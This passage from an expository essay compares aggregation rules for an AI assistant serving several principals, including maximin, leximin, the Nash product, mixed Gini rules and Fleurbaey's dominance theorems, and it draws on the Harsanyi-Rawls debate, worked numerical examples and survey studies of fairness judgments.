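The minority would have the same influence if it were 1% of users or 0.1%, because the formula ignores the size of a group. This protects people whom the majority would always outvote, but it also lets a very small group hold everyone else at 2 when they could have had 4. Whoever divides users into groups therefore has a lot of power over the result. (If the system can tell which kind of user it is talking to, it can give each the answer they want, and the conflict disappears.)

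Maximin may also make people more willing to use a shared system. A firm might refuse to join a common delivery planner if the planner could sacrifice its deliveries whenever other firms gained more. The firm has less to fear from a planner that keeps the lowest utility as high as possible. Peres (2021) defends the difference principle on similar grounds in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, arguing that it gives people more reason to keep cooperating once they know their positions, and that its simplicity makes it easier to agree on. His account of incentives is plausible, but he doesn't test it on real groups.

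Maximizing the lowest utility does not guarantee that everyone gains by joining. Suppose that working alone is worth 6 to one firm and 1 to another. A shared planner can give them 7 and 2, or 5 and 4. Maximin selects 5 and 4, so the first firm would do better alone. If we count only what each firm gains by joining, the options become (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and maximin selects the first, which both firms would accept. Designers who want principals to join voluntarily therefore need to measure each principal's utility relative to what it would have without the system.

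### Objections from Harsanyi and Arrow

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacks both Wald's rule and the difference principle. His example against Wald's rule is a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash and death is the worst possible result, the rule requires staying in New York however unlikely a crash is, and anyone who followed it consistently could never cross a street.

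This example is a weak objection to Rawls, who had already written that the rule is not a suitable guide in general. It also doesn't directly affect maximin over principals, which takes probabilities into account. A similar problem arises, however, when the risk falls on one person and the benefits go to others. Suppose Ann has a utility of 1, and a plan would raise Bob and Cara from 2 to 1,000 but carries a 0.1% risk of reducing Ann to 0. Her expected utility would fall to 0.999, so leximin and both versions of maximin reject the plan.

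Harsanyi's examples about distribution are more damaging. In one, two patients, A and B, have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. With the drug, A, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while B, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to B, the less fortunate patient, although A would gain far more.

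That result depends on how we measure utility. Suppose we count years of life left, and an untreated patient dies at once. Treating A might give A 40 years and B 0, while treating B gives A 0 and B 0.5. The lowest figure is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the options equally and leximin favors treating A. Harsanyi's result requires B to be worse off than A whoever receives the drug, perhaps because we also count the suffering the cancer has caused. If B's utility is −1 with treatment and −2 without it, and A's is never below 0, both maximin and leximin favor treating B.

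His next example avoids this difficulty. Spare resources can go either to advanced mathematics lessons for a gifted person who longs for them, or to training that would slightly help someone with a severe intellectual disability. The disabled person is worse off in both cases, so the difference principle requires the training. Harsanyi then supposes that a very expensive treatment would help such a person slightly but deprive many others of higher education. Arrow makes the same point with medical procedures that barely keep people alive, give them little satisfaction, and reduce the rest of the population to poverty. These objections also apply to leximin, under which higher utilities matter only when the lowest are tied. It improves on maximin only in cases like Cara's expired licence.

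Rawls defends the priority of the worst-off partly through Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. He thinks we treat people as means if we lower the prospects of those who already have less so that others can have more. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a resource to which they have no prior right does not use them as a means. Arrow adds that the difference principle uses the talents of able people to benefit the less able, which also looks like treating people as means. The Kantian principle doesn't clearly favor either maximin or weighted sums.

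Harsanyi also denies that people behind the veil can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you act as if the candidate is at least as likely to win as to lose. He argues that people who choose maximin behind the veil likewise act as if they were almost certain to be worst off, and that nothing justifies that belief.

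People's choices do not always fit a set of probabilities, however. Peres describes a well-known case in which one urn contains 51 red balls and 49 white, and another contains 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn whichever color wins a prize. Preferring it when red wins implies that they expect fewer than 51 red balls in the unknown urn, but preferring it when white wins implies that they expect more than 51. Harsanyi could still call these choices irrational, so the case weakens his claim about what people's choices reveal without showing that their caution is reasonable.

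Arrow shows how someone could use probabilities and still come close to maximin. Let $v_i$ be a positive number for how good a result is for person $i$, before we take their attitude to risk into account. People behind the veil who expect an equal chance of being anyone could rank results by

$$W = \left(\sum_i v_i^{-a}\right)^{-1/a},$$

where a larger $a$ means greater aversion to risk. As $a$ grows without limit, $W$ approaches the lowest $v_i$.

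| Result | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for one person, 20 for the other | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 3 for one person, 4 for the other | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.98 |

With $a = 1$, the unequal result scores higher. With $a = 2$ or more, the more equal result does.

This supports maximin as an AI objective less than it may seem. The people in Arrow's calculation still maximise average expected utility, with utilities of $-v_i^{-a}$, and their caution comes entirely from the shape of that function. Ann's and Bob's utilities come from their choices between gambles, so those utilities already reflect each person's attitude to risk. Applying maximin to them gives the worst-off extra priority, which risk aversion alone cannot justify.

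### Replies on Rawls's behalf

Rawls admits that it seems extraordinary for a billion-dollar gain to the better-off to depend, under maximin, on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. But he thinks such choices would not arise in a society with equal liberties and open opportunities, because higher rewards at the top would mostly pay for things that also help those at the bottom.

Arrow finds this unconvincing because a government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor by cutting both top tax rates and welfare payments. He also points out that if everyone's prospects did rise and fall together, maximin and the sum of utilities would recommend the same policies, so Rawls's reply defends the difference principle only where the choice of rule hardly matters.

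Rawls also replies that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how doctors treat individual patients. Harsanyi quotes this in a postscript and answers that his examples have nothing to do with scale, because a health service must also decide whether to treat hundreds of thousands of patients according to need or benefit. He also asks how many people a case must involve before the principle applies. That question partly misses Rawls's point, which is about the kind of institution as well as the number of people. But a national health service is a major institution, so the larger example still counts against Rawls.

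Limiting the principle to major institutions also does little to support using maximin in an AI system, because a shared assistant makes the small allocations that Rawls excluded. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, finds it unclear how a rule of absolute priority for the worst-off relates to Rawls's considered view. Harsanyi himself accepts maximin as an approximation in areas such as income tax, where it avoids detailed comparisons of people's utilities.

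In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent impartiality between separate people, each with their own life to protect. Harsanyi uses equal probabilities to represent impersonality, where it does not matter whose utility rises or falls as long as the average rises. On this view, neither made a technical mistake, and a theory of rational choice cannot settle which ideal is right. Harsanyi comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he says his equal probabilities can also be read as a moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. But even if Moehler is right, Harsanyi's examples about medicine and education would remain a problem for maximin, because they compare ways of distributing benefits and do not depend on probabilities.

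## Intermediate rules, and the case against aggregating preferences

Several rules fall between the weighted sum and maximin, and some critics reject the whole idea of building an AI objective out of preferences.

### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied bargaining problems, in which people either agree on an option or get a known fallback. If $d_i$ is principal $i$'s utility from the fallback, the *Nash product* of an option is

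$$\prod_i \bigl(U_i(x) - d_i\bigr).$$

The rule selects the option with the highest product of gains among those that leave nobody below their fallback. Without that restriction, two losses would multiply to a positive number. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving another's. The geometric mean of the gains, a kind of average that the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant defends, gives the same ranking.

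Suppose Ann and Bob's assistant has to choose one of three schedules for next month's computing time. If Ann and Bob don't agree, neither gets any time, an outcome worth 0 to each.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Schedule 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Schedule 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The sum selects Schedule 1, maximin selects Schedule 3, and the Nash product selects Schedule 2.

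Nash proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions, provided the parties can also randomise among the options:

- the result is Pareto-optimal;
- if the achievable gains are symmetric between the parties, they gain equally;
- changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale does not change the choice;
- removing options that the rule did not select does not change the choice.

The three schedules illustrate the proof. Dividing Ann's utilities by 7 and Bob's by 3 turns Schedule 2 into (1, 1), Schedule 1 into about (1.43, 0.33), and Schedule 3 into about (0.57, 1.33). No schedule has a sum above 2, so no lottery over them does either, and everything achievable lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The last condition preserves that choice when we remove the unavailable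 points, and the third lets us undo the rescaling and return to Schedule 2. The general proof works the same way. Once we rescale the gains at the highest product to 1 each, no achievable pair can have a sum above 2, because mixing a little of such a pair into (1, 1) would raise the product.

The third condition is the rule's main attraction for an AI system. Suppose we multiply Bob's utilities by 10, which describes his preferences equally well. The schedules become (10, 10), (7, 30) and (4, 40). The sum and maximin swap choices, with the sum now selecting Schedule 3 and maximin Schedule 1, but the Nash product still selects Schedule 2. *FairFRESH* (2026), a study of food recommendations for households, proves this in one line by showing that multiplying one person's gains by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same constant. Designers therefore don't need to know whether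 a utility of 4 means as much for Ann as it does for Bob.

They do need a fallback. If Bob could rent time elsewhere worth 2 to him, Schedule 1 would leave him worse off than no agreement. The gains from the other two would be (7, 1) and (4, 2), with products of 7 and 8, and the rule would switch to Schedule 3. Bob gets a better schedule because he has a better alternative, which makes sense in a negotiation but means that people with poor alternatives get less. Sometimes there is no obvious fallback. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, considers where to build a public facility when everyone wants it nearby. The natural zero is a facility on one's own doorstep, but every other location then has negative utility and the product is undefined. Other zeros are possible, but they lead to different locations.

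A person who cannot gain causes a different problem. If Cara's software licence has expired and her gain is 0 under every option, every product is 0, and the rule cannot rank the options until someone excludes her from the calculation.

Like ex-ante maximin, the Nash product conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem, because it gives a fair coin toss for the whole night a score of $2 \times 2 = 4$ even though both possible results score 0. Schedule 2 does maximise a weighted sum, with weights of 1/7 for Ann and 1/3 for Bob, but those weights come from the gains in this choice and would change with the next one.

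### How the rules treat groups of different sizes

Moulin compares the sum, the Nash product and leximin using the example of a fitness room where each person likes exactly one of five radio stations. To maximise the sum, the manager plays the most popular station all day. Leximin gives every station a fifth of the time, even one with a single fan. The Nash product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, so if half the people like one station, it plays for half the day. A minority keeps some influence under this rule without getting as much as the majority.

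He doesn't think proportional shares are always right. If the stations carried news from people's home towns, equal time would make more sense, because people need the news. If five boats were sinking and a rescuer could reach only one, he thinks the rescuer should go to the one with the most people. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether the utilities measure tastes, needs or lives saved.

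The three rules belong to one family. Suppose all utilities are positive, and the objective is continuous, treats everyone alike and rises whenever anyone's utility does. Suppose also that it meets three conditions:

- it ignores people who get the same utility from both options;
- its ranking does not change if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same number;
- it never objects to narrowing the gap between two people while keeping their total fixed (the *Pigou–Dalton principle*).

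Moulin shows that such an objective must maximise $\sum_i u_i^{\,p}$ with $0 < p \le 1$, or $\sum_i \log u_i$, or $-\sum_i u_i^{-q}$ with $q > 0$. The sum is the case $p = 1$, the sum of logarithms gives the same rankings as the Nash product, and leximin is the limit as $q$ grows. Arrow used a formula that gives the same rankings as the $q$ form to show how risk aversion approaches maximin. Among the three schedules, $p = 0.8$ still selects Schedule 1, $q = 1$ selects Schedule 2, and $q = 2$ selects Schedule 3.

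### Mixing the average with the minimum

Another compromise combines the average and the lowest expected utility directly:

$$(1-t)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i(x) + t\,\min_i U_i(x).$$

The mixing weight $t$ runs from 0, which gives the average, to 1, which gives maximin. The mixture selects Schedule 1 if $t$ is below 0.2, Schedule 2 if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and Schedule 3 if it is above 0.5. The earlier inequality penalty, which subtracts half the gap between Ann's and Bob's utilities from their total, gives the same ranking as $t = 0.5$. The mixture is one of the generalised Gini rules, which weight people's utilities by rank and give the worst-off the most weight.

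In *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, Bossert and Kamaga (2018) derive the mixture from five conditions. The first four imply that the objective depends only on the average and the minimum utility. Three of these four are fairly mild: continuity, the Pigou–Dalton principle, and the condition that one option is better than another if its sorted list of utilities is higher at every position.

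The fourth, the *composite transfer principle*, is harder to accept. It applies when someone in the middle loses utility, part of which goes to the worst-off person and the rest to someone better off. If nobody changes rank, the objective must not count this as a change for the worse. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara move from (4, 9, 10) to (4.5, 5, 13.5). Bob loses 4, of which Ann gains only 0.5 and Cara, who already had the most, gains 3.5. The average is unchanged and the minimum is higher, so the mixture counts this as an improvement whenever $t$ is above 0. The Nash product falls from 360 to about 304. Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020), in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*, note that the strong Pareto principle and Hammond Equity together imply the composite transfer principle, so anyone who accepts leximin's axioms must accept it too. Someone who wants a compromise because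 Hammond Equity seems too extreme has less reason to accept the principle.

The fifth condition turns this dependence on the average and the minimum into the formula above. It requires the ranking to stay the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to them all. Designers must therefore be able to compare both levels and gains in utility across people, whereas the sum requires comparing only gains and leximin only levels.

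These conditions don't determine $t$, and the same value can have very different effects in groups of different sizes. With $t = 0.5$ and two people, a gain of 1 to the worse-off person counts as much as a gain of 3 to the other. With 1,000 people, a gain of 1 to the worst-off person counts as much as a gain of 1,001 to any one of the others.

### What people judge fair

Since the axioms leave these choices open, several researchers have asked people which results they find fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the best compromise among three proposals from a health department, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by \$101 for two groups and \$1 for the third, while another cuts it by \$51 for everyone. The first has the higher sum of savings (203 against 153), but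 the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times and years of life.

The main test used scenarios in which every outcome was 1, 51 or 101 and the two rules disagreed. Each of the four conditions, three with charts and one without, had 102 participants. With charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the Nash product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%, where guessing would give 33% for each. When both rules favored the same proposal, people without charts chose it only 42% of the time, so many of them may not have taken in the numbers.

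Moore and colleagues conclude that people prefer the Nash product over the sum, a sum with a penalty for inequality, and maximin. However, the Nash product and leximin rank every combination of the outcomes 1, 51 and 101 in the same order, so the main test supports leximin just as well. A second set of scenarios, with outcomes anywhere from 1 to 101, can distinguish the two rules, and people again favored the Nash product over the sum.

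The results also don't refute the weighted sum. Participants saw dollars, minutes and years, not utilities. Someone who thinks each extra dollar matters less than the last could choose \$51 for everyone to maximise total utility. If utility is the logarithm of money, the proposal with the largest sum of utilities is always the one with the largest product of dollar gains.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, favored the Nash product over the sum even more than people did. But in the scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 and 101 where both rules agreed, GPT-4 did better than chance only when the prompt described how to compute the product. Smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

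In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three computer-controlled players. The four players' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants expected to earn more money from a larger harvest. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose between these principles, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

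In the first study, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 9.3, although the confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. In the two largest studies, it multiplied them by 2.6 and 2.2. The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Participants' explanations suggest that they cared more about fairness than about avoiding risk.

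When the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts, the veil had no clear effect on which one people chose, although those behind it still mentioned fairness more often. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that without a description in words, people may be less likely to do the moral reasoning that changes their choice. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may have influenced participants in the other studies. Chance decided who got which of the four fields, so participants were closer to Harsanyi's observer than to Rawls's parties, who have no basis for assigning probabilities.

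The studies offered only two principles, so nobody could ask for a guaranteed minimum and a high total. That combination had support in an older experiment by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts for AI agents. In the original, 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income:

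- maximise the lowest income;
- maximise the average;
- maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum;
- maximise the average with a limit on inequality.

This kind of rule would select Schedule 2 for Ann and Bob if the guaranteed minimum were 2, but someone would have to set that minimum.

A more recent survey, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), asked people to choose between distributions of life satisfaction that differed in both average and inequality, without knowing their own place in them. Such choices can show how much average satisfaction people would give up for more equality, so they are more useful for setting a mixing weight than a choice between two principles.

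Data of this kind can help predict which rule users will accept, but they can't show that a popular rule is right. Weidinger and colleagues say their own results "cannot conclusively settle the question". Adopting the rule most respondents prefer would also mean combining their views by majority vote, which is itself a rule that needs defending.

### Agreed standards instead of aggregate preferences

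Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that all these rules are wrong to take preferences as the target, because preferences are only evidence of what people value. In their view, an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated.

One of their examples is a survey asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't show whether copying the stories is acceptable, and an agreed standard could give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, the people who rate answers for training a model usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. If most of them fail to notice some form of discrimination, averaging their ratings will hide it.

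Zhi-Xuan et al. also argue against a single system that maximises the preferences of all humanity. They think the best plan would be too hard to compute, that developers have no incentive to build such an impartial system, and that it would concentrate too much power. These objections matter much less in the case of two colleagues and a computing cluster. But the researchers' doubts about comparing people's utilities do apply there, because every rule discussed so far except the Nash product needs some such comparison.

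A standard for the cluster might be that Ann and Bob alternate nights and that a job with a deadline goes first. The assistant could follow it without comparing their utilities. But if Bob has deadlines every week and Ann rarely does, the deadline rule favors Bob and strict alternation favors Ann. Each standard gives each of them some expected utility, so choosing a standard raises the same problem as choosing a schedule. If they bargain, the person with the better fallback has an advantage, and if they choose behind a veil of ignorance, they face the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls again.

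*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) likewise notes that people could choose an AI system's principles through an earlier social-choice procedure. It also describes a system that would rate each answer by several principles and then learn to combine the ratings, treating the principles as voters. Principles that people have agreed on can still conflict, just as people can, and the system then needs a way to weigh them.

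Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that parties will sometimes fail to agree. They suggest following standards that the parties would accept in a hypothetical agreement, or letting each party run its own system when this does little harm to others. Separate systems don't help when there is only one cluster. Predicting what the parties would accept requires a model of bargaining, such as the Nash product.

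Their better reply is that aggregation needs agreement too, because somebody has to decide how to compare and weight people's preferences. They think people will agree more easily on a few standards than on a scale for ranking every possible result. This seems plausible for standards that cover many decisions, since Ann can accept losing the cluster tonight if she will have it tomorrow. A rigid standard can still produce results that nobody wants, for instance when each user has an important job on the other's night, so the standard should let them swap nights if both agree.

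Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't rule out aggregation formulas either. They regard a formula as a tool that people should judge by how well it serves the standards they have agreed on. For example, when raters disagree about whether an answer is harmful, a system might give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Ann and Bob could likewise alternate on ordinary nights and agree in advance on a formula for nights when both have an urgent job.

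## Dominance against the Pareto principle

In the coin example, neither form of maximin satisfies both statewise dominance and the ex-ante Pareto principle. Ex-ante maximin chooses the coin toss because each principal then expects 2 instead of 1.5. This violates dominance, because ex-ante maximin ranks the split above the toss's result whichever way the coin lands. Ex-post maximin satisfies dominance by choosing the split, but it violates the Pareto principle because Ann and Bob both expect more from the toss. The equal-weight sum satisfies both conditions because it ranks utilities of (4, 0) above (1.5, 1.5), even though one principal gets nothing.

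Any objective that ranks the split above both (4, 0) and (0, 4) faces the same conflict, because dominance then requires it to choose the split and the Pareto principle requires it to choose the toss. The Nash product fails in the same way as ex-ante maximin. An average of the two maximin scores also violates one of the principles. The assistant tosses the coin and violates dominance if the ex-ante score makes up more than three-quarters of the average, and splits the night and violates the Pareto principle if it makes up less.

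In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) thinks dominance is the condition to keep. He imagines an adviser who ranks results exactly as the decision-maker does but also knows which state is true. Anyone should follow such an adviser, and when one option has the better result in every state, the decision-maker can work out the advice without hearing it.

He also gives an example of what can go wrong without dominance. Suppose climate change will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse, and in both cases the distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. Nobody's expected utility has to fall, because everyone has a chance of gaining. A rule based only on expected utilities then treats the change as harmless, even though it ranks both possible results as disasters.

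### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey asks how much of the Pareto principle can survive if we keep dominance and dislike inequality. He assumes a fixed population, comparable utilities and a single set of probabilities. Besides the statewise dominance defined earlier, he uses a weak version, under which an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state. To either version he adds two limited forms of the Pareto principle:

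- *weak Pareto for equal risk*: if both options give all principals the same utility as one another in every state, and everyone's expected utility is higher under one of them, the objective must prefer it;
- *weak Pareto for no risk*: if neither option involves risk and everyone is better off under one of them, the objective must prefer it.

His first theorem says that an objective meeting these conditions must rank options by the expected value of their *equally distributed equivalent*. For a list of utilities $u$, this is the number $e(u)$ such that giving everyone exactly $e(u)$ would be as good as $u$. The equivalent of (4, 0) is 2 under the equal-weight sum, which ignores inequality, and 0 under maximin. An objective between the two might average the square roots of the utilities and then square the result:

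$$e(4,0)=\left(\frac{\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{0}}{2}\right)^2=1.$$

A third option, C, shows how this works under risk. The assistant gives up tonight's booking and asks for a larger machine that could run both jobs in full. If the coin lands heads, the owner agrees, and Ann and Bob both get 4. Otherwise neither job runs, and both get 0.

| Equivalent under the square-root rule | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
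|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, toss for the night | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B, split the night | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Option C, ask for the larger machine | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Each principal expects 2 from A and 2 from C, but only A leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing. The rule ranks C first and A last.

Without the final squaring, the assistant would add up the square roots in each state and take the expected value, so C would score 2 and the split about 2.45. The assistant would then reject C, although both principals prefer it and it cannot lead to any inequality. Weak Pareto for equal risk excludes such rules.

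The proof replaces each option with one that, in every state, gives everyone the equally distributed equivalent of their original utilities. The two options are equally good in each state, so by dominance they are equally good overall. Within each state, the new option gives everyone the same utility, so weak Pareto for equal risk applies, and the option with the higher expected equivalent must rank higher. The equivalent is unique because, by weak Pareto for no risk, raising everyone's utility is always an improvement.

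Unlike Harsanyi, Fleurbaey does not assume that the objective maximises expected utility. The expected value enters through the principals, because their own expected utilities decide every case of equal risk. The theorem does not settle ties unless the objective is continuous. Leximin, for example, ranks (1, 5) above (1, 1) but below any equal list with a higher value, such as (1.01, 1.01). No equal list is exactly as good as (1, 5), so Fleurbaey uses the threshold of 1 instead.

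Some people reject the equal-risk condition because bad luck that strikes everyone at once is a catastrophe. Fleurbaey replies that this intuition comes from fear for later generations, whom the population should already include. His inequality-averse rules in fact favor shared risks. Consider three hazards that threaten two people, each with one expected death:

- exactly one of them is certain to die;
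- each has an independent one-half chance of dying;
- both die or both survive, with equal probability.

Suppose two people each face a 50% chance of death, with survival worth 4 and death 0. The square-root rule, which averages the square roots of their welfare and squares the result, gives an expected loss of 3 if exactly one of them will die, 2.5 if their risks are independent, and 2 if they will either both live or both die. Rules based only on each person's own chances cannot distinguish these hazards, but Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may kill nobody.

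### Ex-post leximin and generalised Gini rules

The square-root rule follows the principals' expected utilities only when the principals fare equally. Suppose Bob gets 1 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 4.8 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1. The gamble gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and leaves Bob no worse off. But it scores 2.5 and the certain option scores about 2.55, so the rule selects the certain option even though Ann prefers the gamble.

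Fleurbaey looks for rules that defer to expected utility more often. He says an option involves *reranking* if someone is ahead of another person in one state and behind them in another. Ann's gamble involves no reranking, because she never falls below Bob. The coin toss does involve reranking, because Ann is ahead on heads and Bob is ahead on tails.

His *strong Pareto for non-reranking risk* compares only options without reranking. If one of these options gives everyone at least as much expected utility as another, the objective must rank the first at least as high, and strictly higher if someone also gets more. This condition includes both limited Pareto conditions in the first theorem.

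The second theorem combines it with weak dominance, anonymity and a version of Hammond Equity. This version applies when one principal is better off than another in every state, both before and after a change. If the change raises the worse-off principal's utility in every state, lowers the other's and affects nobody else, the objective must not rank the new option below the old one. Ex-post leximin is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

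The proof sorts the utilities in each state from lowest to highest. Anonymity and dominance imply that the sorted option is as good as the original. The sorted option involves no reranking, so only the expected value at each position matters. The earlier derivation of leximin then applies to these expected values. For the coin toss, the lowest utility is 0 and the highest is 4 in both states, so the expected values are 0 and 4. For the split, both are 1.5, so leximin selects the split.

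Ex-ante leximin satisfies every condition in this theorem except dominance. The equal-weight sum satisfies all of them except Hammond Equity.

Fleurbaey's third theorem replaces Hammond Equity with continuity, which prevents the absolute priority that leximin gives to the worst-off. The objective must then be an *ex-post generalised Gini rule*, which chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \sum_s p(s)\,u_{(k)}(x,s).$$

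Here $u_{(k)}(x,s)$ is the $k$-th lowest utility in state $s$, and each $\alpha_k$ is a fixed positive weight. Equal weights give the ordinary sum, while weights that decrease as $k$ increases give priority to whoever does worse in each state. The mixture of the average and the minimum belongs to this family if the assistant applies it state by state.

With two principals, let the lower utility have a weight of $\alpha$ and the higher a weight of $1-\alpha$. The coin toss scores $4(1-\alpha)$, so the split wins if $\alpha$ is above 0.625. Designers cannot save the ex-ante Pareto principle by choosing a slightly lower weight, because every $\alpha$ above one-half violates it for some value of half a night. For example, if half a night were worth 1.7 to each principal and $\alpha$ were 0.6, the split would win by 1.7 to 1.6, although each principal expects 2 from the toss.

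Looking at results instead of prospects can also change who counts as worst off. Fleurbaey describes compulsory full insurance that charges the same premium to low-risk poor people and high-risk richer people. If enough of the population is high-risk, the poor pay more than their own risk justifies and their expected utility falls, so an ex-ante egalitarian rule rejects the policy. But the people who end up worst off are the poor who have an accident, and the insurance helps them, so an ex-post rule with enough aversion to inequality approves it.

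### People whom the choice does not affect

When Ann gambles and Bob's utility stays the same, it seems odd that his utility should influence the decision. Fleurbaey's *weak Pareto for subgroup equal risk* removes that influence in a limited set of cases. It applies when the members of a group have the same utility as one another in every state, and the utility of everyone outside the group doesn't depend on the state or the choice. If every member has a higher expected utility under one option, the objective must rank that option higher.

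His fourth theorem shows that if an objective meets both this condition and dominance, there are non-negative weights, not all zero, for which it ranks one option above another whenever the first has the higher weighted sum of expected utilities. The following example, which adds numbers to Fleurbaey's construction, shows why an objective that is averse to inequality has trouble meeting both.

| | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
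|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gambles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Ann gambles | 4.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Both gamble | 2.95 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 0.95 |

Ann expects 2.05 from gambling alone, and her gamble does not affect Bob, so the subgroup condition ranks it above no gambling. Both principals expect only 1.95 from the joint gamble, so the condition ranks no gambling above the joint gamble. Ann's solo gamble must therefore rank above the joint one.

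Whichever way the coin lands, the joint gamble makes Ann and Bob equally well off and lowers total utility by only 0.15. Under both the square-root rule and maximin, equality outweighs that loss, so the joint gamble ranks higher in each state, and dominance then contradicts the previous ranking. Under a milder aversion to inequality, equality might not outweigh a loss of 0.15, but we can make the loss as small as we like by adjusting the numbers.

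For the proof, start from the first theorem, which says that the objective maximises the expected value of some $e(u)$. Fix Bob's utility and treat Ann as a subgroup of one. The objective must now follow her expected utility, so $e$ must rise in a straight line as her utility rises. The same holds for Bob. For two people, the only functions with this property have the form

$$e(u_A,u_B)=c+w_Au_A+w_Bu_B+d\,u_Au_B.$$

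But if both have utility $z$, the equivalent must be $z$, so

$$c+(w_A+w_B)z+dz^2=z$$

for every $z$. This is possible only if $c$ and $d$ are zero and the weights add up to 1. What remains is a weighted sum.

This theorem is harder for egalitarians to dismiss than Harsanyi's. They can object to the full Pareto principle on the grounds that everyone may favor a gamble even though someone is certain to lose by it. That objection does not work here, because the members of the subgroup win or lose together. Fleurbaey calls the result "a quite serious challenge" to inequality aversion. In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) later derived expected total utility from statewise dominance and a weak dominance condition for individuals, along with other axioms. Their individual condition applies only if certain correlations stay the same,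 so it avoids some well-known egalitarian objections.

Someone who keeps inequality aversion has to accept that unaffected people can change the decision. Suppose Ann could swap a certain utility of 2 for an even chance of 4.05 or 0.05, and Bob's utility is the same either way. Ex-post leximin allows the swap if Bob has 5 or 0, but rejects it if he has 2, because the expected value of the lowest utility would then fall from 2 to about 1.03.

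In a whole society, the people who face no risk are the dead. It seems strange that decisions about the future should depend on how well past generations lived. Leaving the dead out is also a problem, because the evaluation then depends on when someone makes it.

Fleurbaey thinks these problems are less serious than they look. Under the Gini rules, later generations may take any risk that leaves them better off than their ancestors in every state, and caution about falling below that level resembles familiar ideas of sustainability. Leaving out the dead would rarely cause trouble in practice, since few plans affect only future generations. A rule may also count the inequality created by a gamble as bad and still allow the gamble, if preventing it would make everyone miserable.

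He adds that Bob's presence gives the evaluator relevant information. If Bob has 2, a win for Ann cannot raise the lowest utility above 2, but a loss would reduce it. This argument will persuade only those who already give priority to the lowest utility. It also leaves the practical problem that a shared delivery planner would need to know how well off all the other firms were, including those with no deliveries that day, before approving one firm's gamble.

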